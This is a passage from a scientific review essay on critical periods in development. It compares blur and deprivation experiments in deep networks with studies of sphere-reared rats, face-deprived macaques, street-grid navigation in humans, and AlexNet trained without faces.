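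The groups were small, but the result shows that experience can still shape how a single area of cortex responds to one feature when its response to another already resists change. Even in the youngest ferrets, six hours of exposure left the cells' preferred angles unchanged. This does not settle who was right about the stripes, and the stripe-rearing dispute may never have had a single answer that applied to every feature.

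### Networks with temporary cataracts

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated something like a cataract in artificial networks. They trained a network to sort small photographs, 32 pixels square, into ten categories. For the first *N* epochs, or passes through the training images, they blurred each photograph by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again, which removed the fine detail. They then trained the network on clear photographs for 160 more epochs, as many as a normal network received in total.

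If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never became as accurate as a normally trained one, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors. The researchers also blurred the images for a fixed 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. This reduced final accuracy most when the blur began at about epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and had little or no effect when it began late. The blur reduced accuracy more in deeper networks.

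Turning the images upside down for the same early period did no lasting harm, and neither did shuffling the category labels. An inverted photograph contains the same edges and textures as an upright one, so a network can keep most of what it has learned about them. Human adults likewise adapt to lenses that turn the world upside down. Replacing the images with random noise harmed the network, but less than blurring them did. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurring does more harm because the network wrongly learns that photographs have no fine detail, while from noise it learns nothing about photographs. They compare training on noise with rearing animals in the dark, which can prolong the critical period and so do less lasting damage.

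Their explanation relies on Fisher information, a measure of how much the network's output changes if someone slightly alters its weights. Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the network gives to category *y* for image *x*. The total Fisher information over all the weights is

tr(*F*) = E ‖∇ log *p*(*y*|*x*)‖²

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and E is the average over the training images and over categories drawn from the network's own predictions. Changing a weight with low Fisher information has little effect on the network's predictions, so the researchers treat the total Fisher information as the strength of the network's effective connections. This total rose steeply in early training, then fell once accuracy levelled off, and the network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it.

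They also used Fisher information to measure the strength of connections in each layer. With clear images, the strongest connections were in the middle layers, which handle features of intermediate size. Blur shifted them to the top layers, which handle the image as a whole. The middle layers could recover if the blur ended early, but they stayed weak if it lasted 100 epochs. On this account, a network forms strong connections suited to its first data and later loses the ability to redistribute them.

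The striking correlation between Fisher information and sensitivity doesn't establish the cause, since Fisher information can fall simply because a network's predictions become more confident. In a network with one weight, one input of size 1 and two categories, Fisher information equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the first category. That is 0.25 when both categories are equally probable and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99 per cent.

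The parallel with kittens is also weaker than it looks. Achille and colleagues plot their curves beside data from kittens with one eye closed, whose open eye could take over. Their network has only one input, and all of it was blurred, so it had no equivalent of the open eye.

### Competition in a network with two eyes

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, added the second eye and removed almost everything else. A linear network only multiplies and adds, so it is simple enough to describe with exact equations. Theirs has two pathways, each a chain of layers, and the output is the sum of the two. For any one feature of the task, the pathways' strengths *a* and *b* must add up to a target *s*. If each pathway has two equally strong layers, the equations reduce, with a suitable unit of time, to

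d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a* − *b*)  
d*b*/d*t* = 2*b*(*s* − *a* − *b*)

The term in brackets is the remaining error. It drives growth in both pathways, but each also grows in proportion to its own strength. Suppose *s* is 1, both pathways start at 0.001, and the second is blocked until the first reaches 0.1. From then on both grow by the same percentage, so the first stays 100 times stronger, and they finish at about 0.99 and 0.01. If each pathway has only one layer, the factors 2*a* and 2*b* disappear, so both grow by the same amount and finish at about 0.55 and 0.45. Depth therefore turns a temporary head start into near-total dominance. Blocking a pathway after both have reached 0.5 changes nothing, because no error remains.

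Simulations of four-layer pathways behaved the same way. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. Blocking a pathway in mid-training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned. They also recreated Guillery's experiment by permanently removing one feature from the open pathway. The pathway that had been blocked at first then learned that feature and no others.

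The network's final answers were the same in all these cases. Only each pathway's contribution had changed, so the damage would show up only if someone then blocked the dominant pathway. Similarly, the kittens got about well enough until the experimenters covered the good eye. The model is a poorer match for kittens with both eyes closed. Their connections deteriorated, whereas a blocked pathway in the model stays exactly as it was, so blocking both only delays learning.

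The same three researchers found a similar effect in a more realistic network. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, sent the left half of each photograph down one pathway and the right half down another. They scored each unit by how much its response varied with each half:

(variation with left − variation with right) / (variation with left + variation with right)

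A score of 1 means that the unit depends only on the left half and −1 only on the right, much as cells at the two ends of Hubel and Wiesel's scale respond to only one eye. When one side had been blurred for long enough, the units still depended only on the other side after 180 epochs of clear images. Pairing halves from different photographs, which resembles a squint, also reduced accuracy, though by less. Networks that also had to reconstruct each side from the other were much more resistant to such harm.

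Competition can thus produce an early period of high sensitivity without any biochemistry or ageing. Whether the harm is permanent depends partly on what comes afterwards. In another experiment, Kleinman and colleagues trained linear networks to fill in a table of 10,000 numbers from 2,000 of them. Networks with several layers did worse if they had first trained for a long time on a table with a more complex structure. With 4,000 of the numbers available, the early training made no difference, because there were far fewer ways to fit the new table wrongly.

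### Resetting the learning rate

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the loss of accuracy from early blur and then removed almost all of it by resetting the learning rate, which sets how far a network's weights move in response to each error. Like Achille and colleagues, Pawlak reduced the rate by 3 per cent after every epoch, a common way of letting a network settle. After 140 epochs of blur, the rate is about a seventieth of its initial value, so the weights can barely change when the network first receives clear images. When Pawlak restored the starting rate as the images cleared, accuracy nearly matched that of a network trained only on clear images. Smaller resets recovered less of the lost accuracy.

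The reset worked even better for networks that began training with only 1,000 clear images, 2 per cent of the full set. Such networks normally end up less accurate than those that have all the images from the beginning, but the reset closed that gap completely.

Achille and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They showed that early blur also does lasting harm when the learning rate is constant, so a declining rate cannot be the whole cause. But their constant rate was 0.001, a hundredth of Pawlak's starting rate, and Pawlak suggests that a constantly low rate can trap a network just as a falling one can. When Pawlak degraded only some of the categories, the network went on to confuse them with others, and resetting the learning rate did less to fix this.

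This weakens an argument that Achille and colleagues made about brains from their work on networks. They argued that critical periods may come from how learning systems process information, because networks show critical periods without the biochemical changes that make an ageing brain less plastic. But a network's learning rate is its closest equivalent to plasticity. If restoring the learning rate removes nearly all the harm, the blur experiment fits fairly well with biologists' usual explanation that the brain becomes less able to change.

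Pawlak's result doesn't rule out competition, however. In Kleinman and colleagues' equations, the losing pathway stops growing because no error is left, so raising the learning rate has no effect. Clear images cause new errors in a network trained on blurred ones, so the network can keep learning. Opening a second eye may cause no new errors if the first eye is already enough for the task. To help the weaker pathway, one would have to block the stronger one, as doctors do when they patch a child's good eye. The monkeys also needed a plastic cortex. Closing the stronger eye restored the weaker one at three weeks, when the cortex was still plastic, but not at one year.

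### When poor vision helps

Human infants start with blurred vision, weak colour perception and low sensitivity to contrast, and most grow up to see well. In 2018, Vogelsang, Sinha and colleagues proposed that the blur is useful because a learner that cannot see fine detail has to combine information across large parts of an image, which helps it recognise faces. They found that a network trained on blurred faces and then on sharp ones developed units that did this, and it recognised faces over a wider range of sharpness than a network trained only on sharp images.

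Their evidence from children is indirect. People treated late for cataracts start to see with sharper vision than a newborn has, and they often have lasting trouble perceiving how the features of a face are arranged. In 2024 the same group reported that ten such children were much worse at recognising objects in pictures when the colour was removed, while removing it made no difference to other children of the same age. Networks trained on colour images from the start relied on colour in a similar way, but networks trained first on grey images did not. The children had also missed years of ordinary sight, so the lack of an early period of blurred, colourless vision is only one possible cause.

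In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) compiled measurements of human sight from birth to age 25. They degraded a network's training images to match, with sharpness, contrast and colour improving as training went on. They then tested the network on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. Adults identify such pictures by shape about 96 per cent of the time. A standard network did so 34 per cent of the time and was 63 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs. One version of the graded training raised the use of shape to 70 per cent and accuracy to 65 per cent. A stronger version raised the use of shape to 83 per cent but lost about four points of accuracy.

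Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, obtained similar benefits in networks that learn from unlabelled video. They first showed the networks blurred, nearly grey images and moved to normal ones over the first 30 per cent of training. These networks recognised objects and judged depth better than conventionally trained ones, including on images unlike those they had trained on.

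Blur helped these networks but badly harmed those in Achille and colleagues' experiment. One difference is duration. In the 83 per cent version of Lu and colleagues' training, the first simulated year takes up only 4 per cent of the epochs, whereas Achille and colleagues' networks had 40 epochs of blur followed by 160 clear ones, so blur took up 20 per cent. But Cai and colleagues blurred their images for about a quarter of training, so duration cannot fully explain the different results. Their blur also weakened in stages, which lets a network begin learning finer detail before it has settled on coarse features. The tests differed too, and a network can lose accuracy on clear photographs while getting better at handling distorted ones.

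The order in which a network sees degraded images affects how much it relies on shape. When Lu and colleagues showed a network the same range of degraded images in random order, it relied on shape less than one that saw them in developmental order. Blur played a minor part. A network trained on images that gradually improved only in sharpness chose shape 41 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for one trained on images that gradually improved only in contrast. If infants benefit in the same way, their poor sensitivity to contrast may help them more than the blur that most earlier studies concentrated on.

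## Rats raised inside spheres

The experiments on kittens' visual cortex inspired a similar test of cells that respond to an animal's location, which no single sense organ detects. A place cell, in a rat's hippocampus, fires when the rat is in one part of its surroundings and is nearly silent elsewhere. A grid cell, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many evenly spaced spots across the floor, each with six neighbours, like the holes in a Chinese chequers board. A head-direction cell fires whenever the rat faces a certain way, wherever it is.

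A rat pup's head-direction cells already behave like an adult's when it first leaves the nest, at about two weeks old. Grid cells mature several days later, at about the age when pups become good at finding their way. Practice at navigating might therefore complete the grid, or grid cells and navigation might both simply need three weeks to develop. Ulsaker-Janke and colleagues tested these explanations by removing the walls and corners that young rats normally navigate by. Walls were an obvious choice because the shape of a box can distort an adult rat's grid.

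### Grid cells after months without corners

Researchers raised ten rats in frosted plastic spheres up to a metre across, nine in plain frosted cubes, and five in large wire cages with several levels, toys and running wheels. In the spheres, the water bottle hung from the centre of the top, because a bottle at one side would have shown the rats which way they were facing. Bedding, food pellets and littermates still provided some landmarks, but not reliable ones. At an average age of about 14 weeks, each rat entered a square box for the first time while electrodes recorded from its entorhinal cortex.

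To decide whether a cell was a grid cell, the researchers mapped its firing across the box and measured how well the map's repeating pattern matched itself after rotation. A grid cell's pattern matches after turns of 60 and 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. The score is the poorer match from the first group minus the best match from the second. If a cell's correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 at 60 and 120 degrees, and no higher than 0.1 at the other angles, it scores 0.5. To pass, a cell had to beat 99 per cent of the scores from shuffled data, which for the sphere group on day 1 meant scoring above 0.42. These are the numbers of cells that passed in the larger of two test boxes, 1.5 metres wide:

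| Where the rats lived | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere from birth | 2 of 31 | 0 of 21 | 1 of 32 | 6 of 28 |
| Cube from birth | 4 of 27 | 12 of 54 | 4 of 32 | – |
| Enriched cage from birth | 8 of 53 | 11 of 37 | 9 of 33 | – |
| Sphere in adulthood only | 8 of 47 | 13 of 53 | 6 of 50 | – |

The first day's counts are weak evidence on their own. If the 14 grid cells in the three groups reared differently from birth had been distributed at random among their 111 cells, the sphere group would have had two or fewer about one time in five. The difference is much clearer over three days, when 3 of 84 cells in the sphere group were grid cells, compared with 48 of 236 in the cube and enriched groups. But the same cells were often recorded on successive days, and the sphere group's 31 cells on day 1 came from only five rats. The paper's statistical tests treat every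 cell as independent, so they overstate the certainty of the result. Two more sphere-reared rats moved up from the smaller box partway through, so the rise by day 7 may partly reflect the change in animals.

The cube group had normal numbers of grid cells, so dull surroundings alone do not explain the sphere group's shortage. The last row of the table comes from four rats that grew up in enriched cages, moved into spheres at about three months old and stayed there for more than ten weeks. They had no shortage of grid cells, so long confinement in a sphere doesn't suppress grid cells in rats that have already experienced corners. This doesn't demonstrate a sensitive period, because these rats were older than the sphere-reared rats when they entered the sphere and also had months of experience with walls, and either difference could have protected them.

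Head-direction cells were unaffected. On day 1 they made up 8 of 31 cells in the sphere group, 10 of 27 in the cube group and 11 of 53 in the enriched group. This fits with *Coherence among Head Direction Cells before Eye Opening in Rat Pups* (Bjerknes, Langston and colleagues, 2015), which found that these cells work together before pups can see.

### A grid with nothing to hold it in place

The sphere-reared rats may have had working grid cells. The score comes from a map averaged over 20 minutes or more, so a cell can pass only if its grid stays still relative to the box. If a cell's firing spots are 50 centimetres apart and the pattern slips sideways by 25 centimetres halfway through, the later spots fall in gaps between the earlier ones. The averaged map could then easily fail the test, even though the cell fired in a perfect grid both before and after the slip.

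Ulsaker-Janke and colleagues suggest that something like this happened, and that the rats needed a few days to learn how to anchor their grids to a room of an unfamiliar shape. In their home spheres, many cells did fire in compact, well-defined spots. Each spike from these rats' cells carried an average of 0.38 bits of information about location, compared with 0.52 in the cube group and 0.51 in the enriched group, a difference that was not statistically significant. This supports the suggestion only modestly, because the home enclosures were too small to show whether the spots formed a grid, and with so few animals a real deficit of a quarter could have gone undetected.

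Researchers can look for the grid in a way that doesn't depend on the room. As a rat runs in a straight line along one axis of the grid, the combination of active cells in a group of grid cells with the same spacing changes, then returns to the starting combination after one grid spacing. The same happens along a second axis. The possible combinations therefore wrap around in two directions, like positions on the surface of a doughnut, or torus. This structure depends only on which cells fire together, so researchers can detect it in a sleeping animal.

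The Norwegian team had recorded too few cells to try this. In *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) recorded far more, up to about 1,000 at once in sleeping pups, according to a seminar summary from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre. They found the doughnut ten days after birth, before the pups' eyes and ears open and before they can walk on all fours. Head-direction cells showed their corresponding structure, a ring, by day 9. Once the pups began exploring at around day 15, both structures gradually lined up with landmarks, and by three weeks the grid cells fired at stable locations.

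This makes the anchoring explanation much more plausible. A ten-day-old pup's doughnut doesn't yet represent place in the strict sense, because it carries no information about where the pup is. Experience links it to the outside world. But the pups had not spent months in a sphere, and early connections can deteriorate without the right experience, as they did in kittens with both eyes closed. The sphere-reared rats' grid cells appeared within a week, which suggests that the underlying structure had survived, but the researchers in that study could not check this.

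### A straight track with similar ends

A second sphere-rearing study, *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics of rodent hippocampal sequential cell assemblies* (Farooq and Dragoi, 2024), found that the hippocampus's map of a straight line was itself distorted, whereas poor anchoring would leave the grid intact. The rats were much younger than those in the first study. Five lived in white plastic spheres from birth until they were 24 days old, and five of about the same age came from rectangular cages. Each ran along a straight track one metre long while electrodes recorded from dozens of hippocampal neurons.

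The researchers worked out how often each cell fired at each point on the track. They then used Bayes' rule to estimate the rat's position in every half-second from the number of times each cell had just fired. The median error was 5.2 centimetres for the sphere-reared rats and 5.3 for the others. The sphere-reared rats' place cells each fired over a longer stretch of track, but many of these stretches overlapped, so the cells together still gave the position accurately.

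The difference appeared when Farooq and Dragoi compared the cells' activity at different places on the track. They listed the firing rates of all the cells at each place and used the correlation between two lists to measure how similar the activity was. They chose pairs of points equally far from the middle of the track, from 24 centimetres apart near the centre to 88 centimetres apart near the ends. As the distance between the points increased, the correlation fell in cage-reared rats but rose in sphere-reared rats, where the cells' activity was more similar at the two ends than at two points near the middle.

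A line bent towards a ring would give roughly this result. If the track were a closed circle, points 24 centimetres apart would stay that far apart, but points 88 centimetres apart would be only 12 centimetres apart the other way round. Bending brings together only pairs more than half a metre apart, which are the pairs on which the two groups of rats differed. The ring can't have closed completely, because activity at the two ends still differed enough for accurate decoding. However, a median error would hide occasional mix-ups, and the decoder did swap one end for the other in some bursts of activity during sleep.

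Food, running speed, stress and slow maturation do not explain the effect. It persisted when the rats ran away from the food at the end of the track, and the groups ran at similar speeds. Sphere-rearing did not raise the level of a stress hormone in the rats' droppings, measured in ten rats per group. Cage-reared pups as young as 15 days already had the normal pattern, so the sphere-reared rats were not just slow to mature.

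It is unclear whether the rats had learned curvature. Their weeks of experience with a continuous curved wall could have been instructive, producing a bent map. But the spheres also had nothing that looks like the end of a path. A rat that has never needed to tell one corner from another might represent both ends of a track as "an end", and that alone would make the two patterns similar. Farooq and Dragoi consider both possibilities and propose recording from sphere-reared rats on curved tracks and on running belts, which have no ends.

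### Four days on tracks

On the second day the rats ran on three tracks joined at right angles. Normally reared rats of this age have a distinct pattern of activity for each track. The sphere-reared rats' patterns overlapped about as much as those of normal pups aged 17 to 20 days. In sleep before and after the first run, the sphere-reared rats' hippocampal activity fell into a median of 13 distinct groups of patterns, compared with 18.5 in the cage-reared rats. Farooq and Dragoi think the brain builds maps of new places partly from patterns it already produces in sleep, so having fewer kinds of pattern would make new maps harder to distinguish.

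Even so, before the sphere-reared rats had seen the first track, some of their sleep activity matched the order of places along it, less often than in the other group but more often than expected by chance. These rats had never encountered a straight edge, so at least part of what the hippocampus needs to represent a straight path develops without that experience.

By day 3, the sphere-reared rats represented the two ends of an unfamiliar track more distinctly than on day 1. By day 4, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the length of place fields, in how similarly the rats represented the two ends of a track, or in how distinctly they represented different tracks. Only four sphere-reared and three cage-reared rats were left by then, and the analysis counted each running direction as a separate case, so this result is weak evidence that no difference remained.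 The improvement within the sphere-reared group is better supported.

Age alone might account for some of the recovery, because the rats were also three days older and no group stayed in spheres until day 27 before seeing its first track. The best evidence that experience contributed is that the rats' map of the track they had run on since day 1 recovered faster than their maps of new tracks.

Farooq and Dragoi doubt that grid cells caused the problems in the hippocampus, so the two studies' results may not share a single cause. Place cells mature earlier than grid cells, and in adults they keep working without direct input from the entorhinal cortex. In both studies, lack of experience with straight walls and corners delayed or distorted the code for space, and a few days outside the sphere mostly corrected this.

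### Growing up among straight streets

Children also grow up in surroundings with different geometry, some among streets on a regular grid and others among winding ones. *Entropy of city street networks linked to future spatial navigation ability* (Coutrot, Manley and colleagues, 2022) compared the navigation skills of 397,162 people from 38 countries. They played a mobile game in which they studied a map and then steered a boat to a series of checkpoints without it. People who had grown up outside cities did better by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. With an advantage this small, a randomly chosen person from outside a city would beat a randomly chosen city-raised person about 54 per cent of the time.

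The gap was larger in some countries than others, at 0.19 in the United States and around zero in Romania. To find out whether street layout explained this, the researchers sorted each city's streets by compass direction into 36 bins of 10 degrees and calculated the entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of streets in bin *i*. A perfect grid, with a quarter of its streets in each of four bins, has an entropy of 2 bits. Streets spread evenly over all 36 bins would give about 5.2 bits. Chicago is an example of a city with low entropy and Prague of one with high entropy. Each country's score was the average for its ten largest cities, weighted by population. The lower the score, the further city-raised people fell behind their compatriots, with a correlation of −0.60.

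In countries with grid-like cities, people raised in cities slightly outperformed people raised outside them on the most regular game levels. Spiers, Coutrot and Hornberger (2022), in *How the environment shapes our ability to navigate*, conclude that such cities adapt people's skills to similar places. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall advantage of growing up outside cities. That advantage increased with the irregularity of the game level even in countries without grid-like cities, and the correlation was not significantly stronger in countries with them.

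The study's weakest point is that players reported only their country and the kind of place they grew up in, so an American raised in a city counts as having grown up on a grid, whatever the streets were like. The link with street layout comes from comparing 38 countries, which differ in many other ways. It held after the researchers adjusted for national wealth, but countries with grid-like cities may also be ones where parents drive their children everywhere, for example.

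Coutrot and colleagues did rule out one objection, that a game about boats favours people from the countryside. They tested 599 Americans on both the original game and a version with a car in city streets, and those who grew up outside cities had a similar advantage in both. Where the participants lived at the time made no significant difference.

This correlational study can show whether a gap exists in people under ordinary conditions, decades after childhood, but not whether the streets caused it. The gap was about as large among older adults as among younger ones, which is hard to reconcile with the findings in rats, whose cells largely recovered within a week. City-raised people may keep navigation habits that lower their scores in the game, or something else about a city childhood may be responsible. Giving adults from grid-like cities several days of practice in irregular virtual towns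 could show whether they catch up as quickly as the rats did.

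## Monkeys and networks that never saw a face

Macaques and people both have patches of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other things, and these patches lie in much the same places in every individual. Some researchers took this regularity as a sign that the patches are inborn, but it may instead come from experience that nearly everyone shares. People who can read also have a patch for text in a consistent place, and writing is far too recent for that patch to have evolved. To test whether face patches depend on seeing faces, researchers raised monkeys that could see almost everything except faces.

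### Raised by people in welders' masks

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, hand-reared three rhesus macaques from birth. The staff who fed and played with them wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the infants could hear and smell them. The infants had toys, soft towels and fur-covered surrogates that moved when the infants did, because earlier work had shown that these help prevent depression in hand-reared infants. Four other macaques grew up normally among other monkeys.

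The deprived monkeys saw some faces during testing, in picture-viewing sessions from about three months old and in a brain scanner from five to seven months. The sessions took at most two hours a week, and faces appeared for only a small part of that. Anything the deprived monkeys learned from these faces would have made them more like the other monkeys, so it can't explain the differences the researchers found.

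By 200 days old, normally raised macaques have four or five face patches along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain. In the deprived monkeys, the preference for faces over objects was weak, varied from one scan to the next or did not appear at all. Arcaro and colleagues measured how consistent the preferences were by correlating each monkey's maps from different sessions. The average correlation was 0.86 in the controls and 0.66 in the deprived monkeys. When they left out the voxels (cubes of brain a millimetre wide) that responded more to objects than to faces, the correlation was still 0.72 in the controls but fell to 0.02 in the deprived monkeys, which showed that the stable part of the deprived monkeys' maps was their response to objects.

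The rest of their visual cortex was close to normal, with regions for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places. They had seen plenty of hands, both their own and the gloved hands of the staff, and their hand-selective area was larger than the controls', averaging 311 voxels against 202.

Arcaro and colleagues think it unlikely that hands took over the unused face territory, as a kitten's open eye takes over cortex from the closed one. The strongest hand responses were deep in the groove, where hand patches normally are, whereas face patches centre nearer its lip. The places where face patches would normally form still responded to faces, though less than to hands or objects. But the researchers don't rule out competition between hands and faces, and with so few monkeys the size of the difference is very uncertain.

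The patches may never have formed, or they may have formed and then disappeared, as some connections apparently did in kittens with both eyes closed. Scanners do not detect face patches in normally raised macaques until they are 150 to 200 days old, and the deprived monkeys' face scans began at 151 to 225 days, so a patch would have had little time to form and disappear. Individual face-selective neurons are harder to rule out, because a patch contains hundreds of thousands of neurons and a scanner could easily miss a scattering of them. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) notes that other researchers have recorded face-selective neurons in macaques less than six weeks old.

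### How looking might decide where a region forms

Experience can explain why a face patch forms, but not why it forms in the same place in every monkey. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that the place depends on where the animal looks. A newborn macaque's visual cortex already contains maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points. Some parts mostly cover the centre of gaze, and others the edges of the visual field.

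An infant soon learns that faces matter, presumably because they come with food, comfort and play, so it looks at them. Faces therefore often appear at the centre of its gaze, and the resulting activity is concentrated in the parts of the map that cover the centre. This activity strengthens some connections at the expense of others, much as Wiesel proposed for the two eyes, and cells with similar inputs end up clustered together. Scenes extend to the edges of vision wherever the animal looks, so scene regions form elsewhere on the map.

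The layout of the control monkeys' patches fits this account. Their face patches mostly covered the centre of gaze, their scene patches mostly covered the edges of the visual field, and their hand patches covered both. Arcaro and Livingstone add that cells covering the centre respond most to small, curved shapes from the start. The future face area would therefore respond at first to round things in general, including clocks, and experience would narrow its response.

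The same process can apparently produce regions for things that no wild monkey sees. Arcaro and Livingstone describe young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart and developed regions for them in consistent places. *Rapid formation of a word-selective area in macaque IT through visual experience* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with written words.

To test the link with looking, Arcaro and colleagues tracked the monkeys' gaze as they viewed pictures, 19 of which prominently showed both faces and hands. On these, all four controls looked more at the faces, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. In pictures with neither, such as one of a hammer, the two groups looked at mostly the same places. The controls preferred faces well before a scanner could detect their face patches, as the account requires.

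We know from this evidence what the monkeys looked at and which regions they developed, but less about the steps in between. A stronger test would let infant monkeys see faces only at the edge of their vision. A face region should then form in the part of the map that covers the edge. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that people blind from birth have face-selective responses in a similar part of the human brain when they touch 3D-printed faces, so looking can't be the only way to acquire a face region.

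### Monkeys that preferred faces before seeing one

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the idea that monkeys learn to look at faces. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) raised infant macaques without letting them see any faces for six months to two years. Before they had seen a real face, the monkeys preferred photographs of human and monkey faces to photographs of objects. They also looked longer at new human and monkey faces than at familiar ones, so they could apparently tell individuals apart. Normally raised monkeys did this only with monkey faces.

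Sugita then let each monkey see the faces of only one species for a month. The monkeys could soon tell apart faces of that species but could no longer tell apart faces of the other, and they had great difficulty regaining the lost ability. Sugita concluded that monkeys are born with a broad template for faces, which becomes specific to the first faces they see.

Arcaro and colleagues dispute the first half of this, noting that in Sugita's statistics neither the deprived monkeys' preference for faces nor their ability to tell faces apart was significant, though both were in the controls. That weakens the case for an inborn template, but with a small group of animals, a real preference could easily fail to reach significance.

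The two experiments also differed in that Sugita compared faces with objects, while Arcaro and colleagues' main test compared faces with hands. A monkey more interested in hands than in faces, and more interested in faces than in objects, would give both results.

The monkeys' age at testing may matter too. The 2024 review *Face processing in animal models* sides with Sugita, citing evidence of an early, coarse representation of faces in three-week-old rhesus macaques that had never seen a face. Arcaro and colleagues also used rhesus macaques, so the fact that Sugita used Japanese macaques probably doesn't explain the disagreement. But Arcaro and colleagues showed their deprived monkeys no faces until three months of age, by which time an inborn preference could have faded for lack of use. They reply that a predisposition that disappears without experience is weak and hard to distinguish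 from learning. That is true at three months, but testing the same deprived monkeys repeatedly from birth would settle the question, because an inborn preference would be present at first and then decline, while a learned one would never appear.

Even a preference present at birth might not be specifically for faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) notes that monkeys also tend to fix their gaze on small round parts of objects where there is no face, real or illusory. Eyes are small, round and dark, so an infant drawn to such features would look at faces more than at most objects, even without a template for a face. Arcaro and colleagues found that all their monkeys tended to look at small dark regions and edges. The easiest way to reconcile both sets of results seems to be that monkeys inherit a preference for certain simple shapes,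 which is enough to draw them to faces in Sugita's test, and learn from experience whether to look more at faces or hands.

### Years among faces

After about a year, Arcaro and colleagues' monkeys joined ordinary social groups, where they could see faces all day. Livingstone told the New Statesman in 2017 that they still didn't look at faces much but seemed "pretty social to us". In the 2024 review, Arcaro and Livingstone write that the monkeys' face regions never became as strong as those of normally raised animals.

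Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, tested three face-deprived monkeys that had since lived with faces for two, three and five years. When shown pairs of pictures, the two with less experience still preferred to look at hands, but the one with five years' experience no longer did. However, recordings from single neurons showed that cells in all three monkeys responded to a mixture of faces and hands, whereas cells in normally raised monkeys responded selectively to faces.

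The researchers also showed the monkeys 18 monkey faces, each with a neutral and a threatening expression. They tried to decode each face's identity in a way that carried over from one expression to the other, and its expression in a way that carried over between individuals. Both worked in the three normally raised monkeys. In the deprived monkeys, including the one that had lost its bias towards hands, the researchers found no significant tuning to either identity or expression.

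A 2026 paper by Sharma and colleagues describes largely the same damage but emphasizes the recovery more. It reports that face-deprived monkeys start looking at faces and acquire face-selective neurons once they live among faces, so this part of the brain can still change long after infancy. But the neurons' responses to faces and hands remain mixed. A cell can respond more to faces than to objects and still be abnormal if it also responds to hands. The neurons' tuning to identity, expression and viewpoint also remains impaired.

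Too little exposure is unlikely to explain the abnormalities that remained, because a normal infant has face patches after about 200 days and these monkeys had lived with faces for at least two years. However, if a monkey prefers hands and spends its time looking at them, faces seldom fall on the centre of its gaze, and its cortex receives much less of the relevant activity than a normal infant's would. Arcaro and Livingstone accept that either a critical period or a difference in what the monkeys looked at could explain the weak face regions. The monkey with five years' experience is some evidence for a critical period, since its neurons were still abnormal after its gaze had changed, but it is only one animal and may have changed its looking habits recently. Training young adult monkeys to look at faces as soon as the masks come off would help to separate the two explanations.

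### A network trained without faces

An ability that monkeys show without having seen faces might come from an inherited face template or from more general mechanisms. A network that starts with random weights has no such template, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained AlexNet, an image-classifying network, on photographs without faces. They used a face detector to remove pictures with faces from a set of 1.28 million images. Two people then checked the rest, and any picture in which either found a human or primate face, a cartoon face or an object made to look like a face was also removed. This left 662,619 images in 736 categories.

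The network was nearly as good as a normal AlexNet at classifying objects. Xu and colleagues then took the output of its fifth layer and trained new classifiers on it, one to tell faces from 204 kinds of object and another to tell 133 people apart:

| Test | Network trained without faces | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a face as a face | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Identifying one of 133 people | 69.3% | 65.9% |

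Guessing would identify the right person less than 1 per cent of the time. The result shows that features learned entirely from other objects carry enough information to tell faces apart. The system as a whole did have experience of faces, because the new classifiers were trained on many of them, including 250 pictures of each person. A network has to develop detectors for many shapes, textures and arrangements of parts to distinguish hundreds of kinds of object, and some combination of these detectors will also separate one face from another. A second type of network, ResNet-18, gave similar results.

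Xu and colleagues also looked for face-selective channels, groups of units that detect the same feature everywhere in an image. They found two in the fifth layer of the deprived network and four in the normal one. The deprived network's channels responded to faces 1.29 times as strongly as to the next-best category, while the normal network's responded 3.63 times as strongly. Five more deprived networks each had one or two such channels.

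The paper is generous in calling these channels a face module. The fifth layer has 256 channels and the test had 205 categories, so an average of 1.25 channels respond most strongly to each category. One or two channels for faces is close to that average, although Xu and colleagues also required the preference to be statistically significant, which slightly strengthens their case. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) goes further than Xu and colleagues, suggesting that a network can detect faces before it has learned anything.

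The deprived network also handled faces much as it handled other objects. The normal network's face channels responded more to upright faces than to upside-down ones, as human face regions do, while the deprived network's face channels responded about equally to both. The deprived network represented faces and bowling pins as more alike than the normal network did. Its representations of individual faces were also less tightly clustered, which may be why it was slightly better at telling people apart and slightly worse at telling faces from objects.

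The normal network had trained on about twice as many images and 264 more categories, so some of these differences, including its sharper selectivity, might partly reflect more training data in general. Removing the same number of images, chosen at random, from the normal network's training set would have been a fairer comparison.

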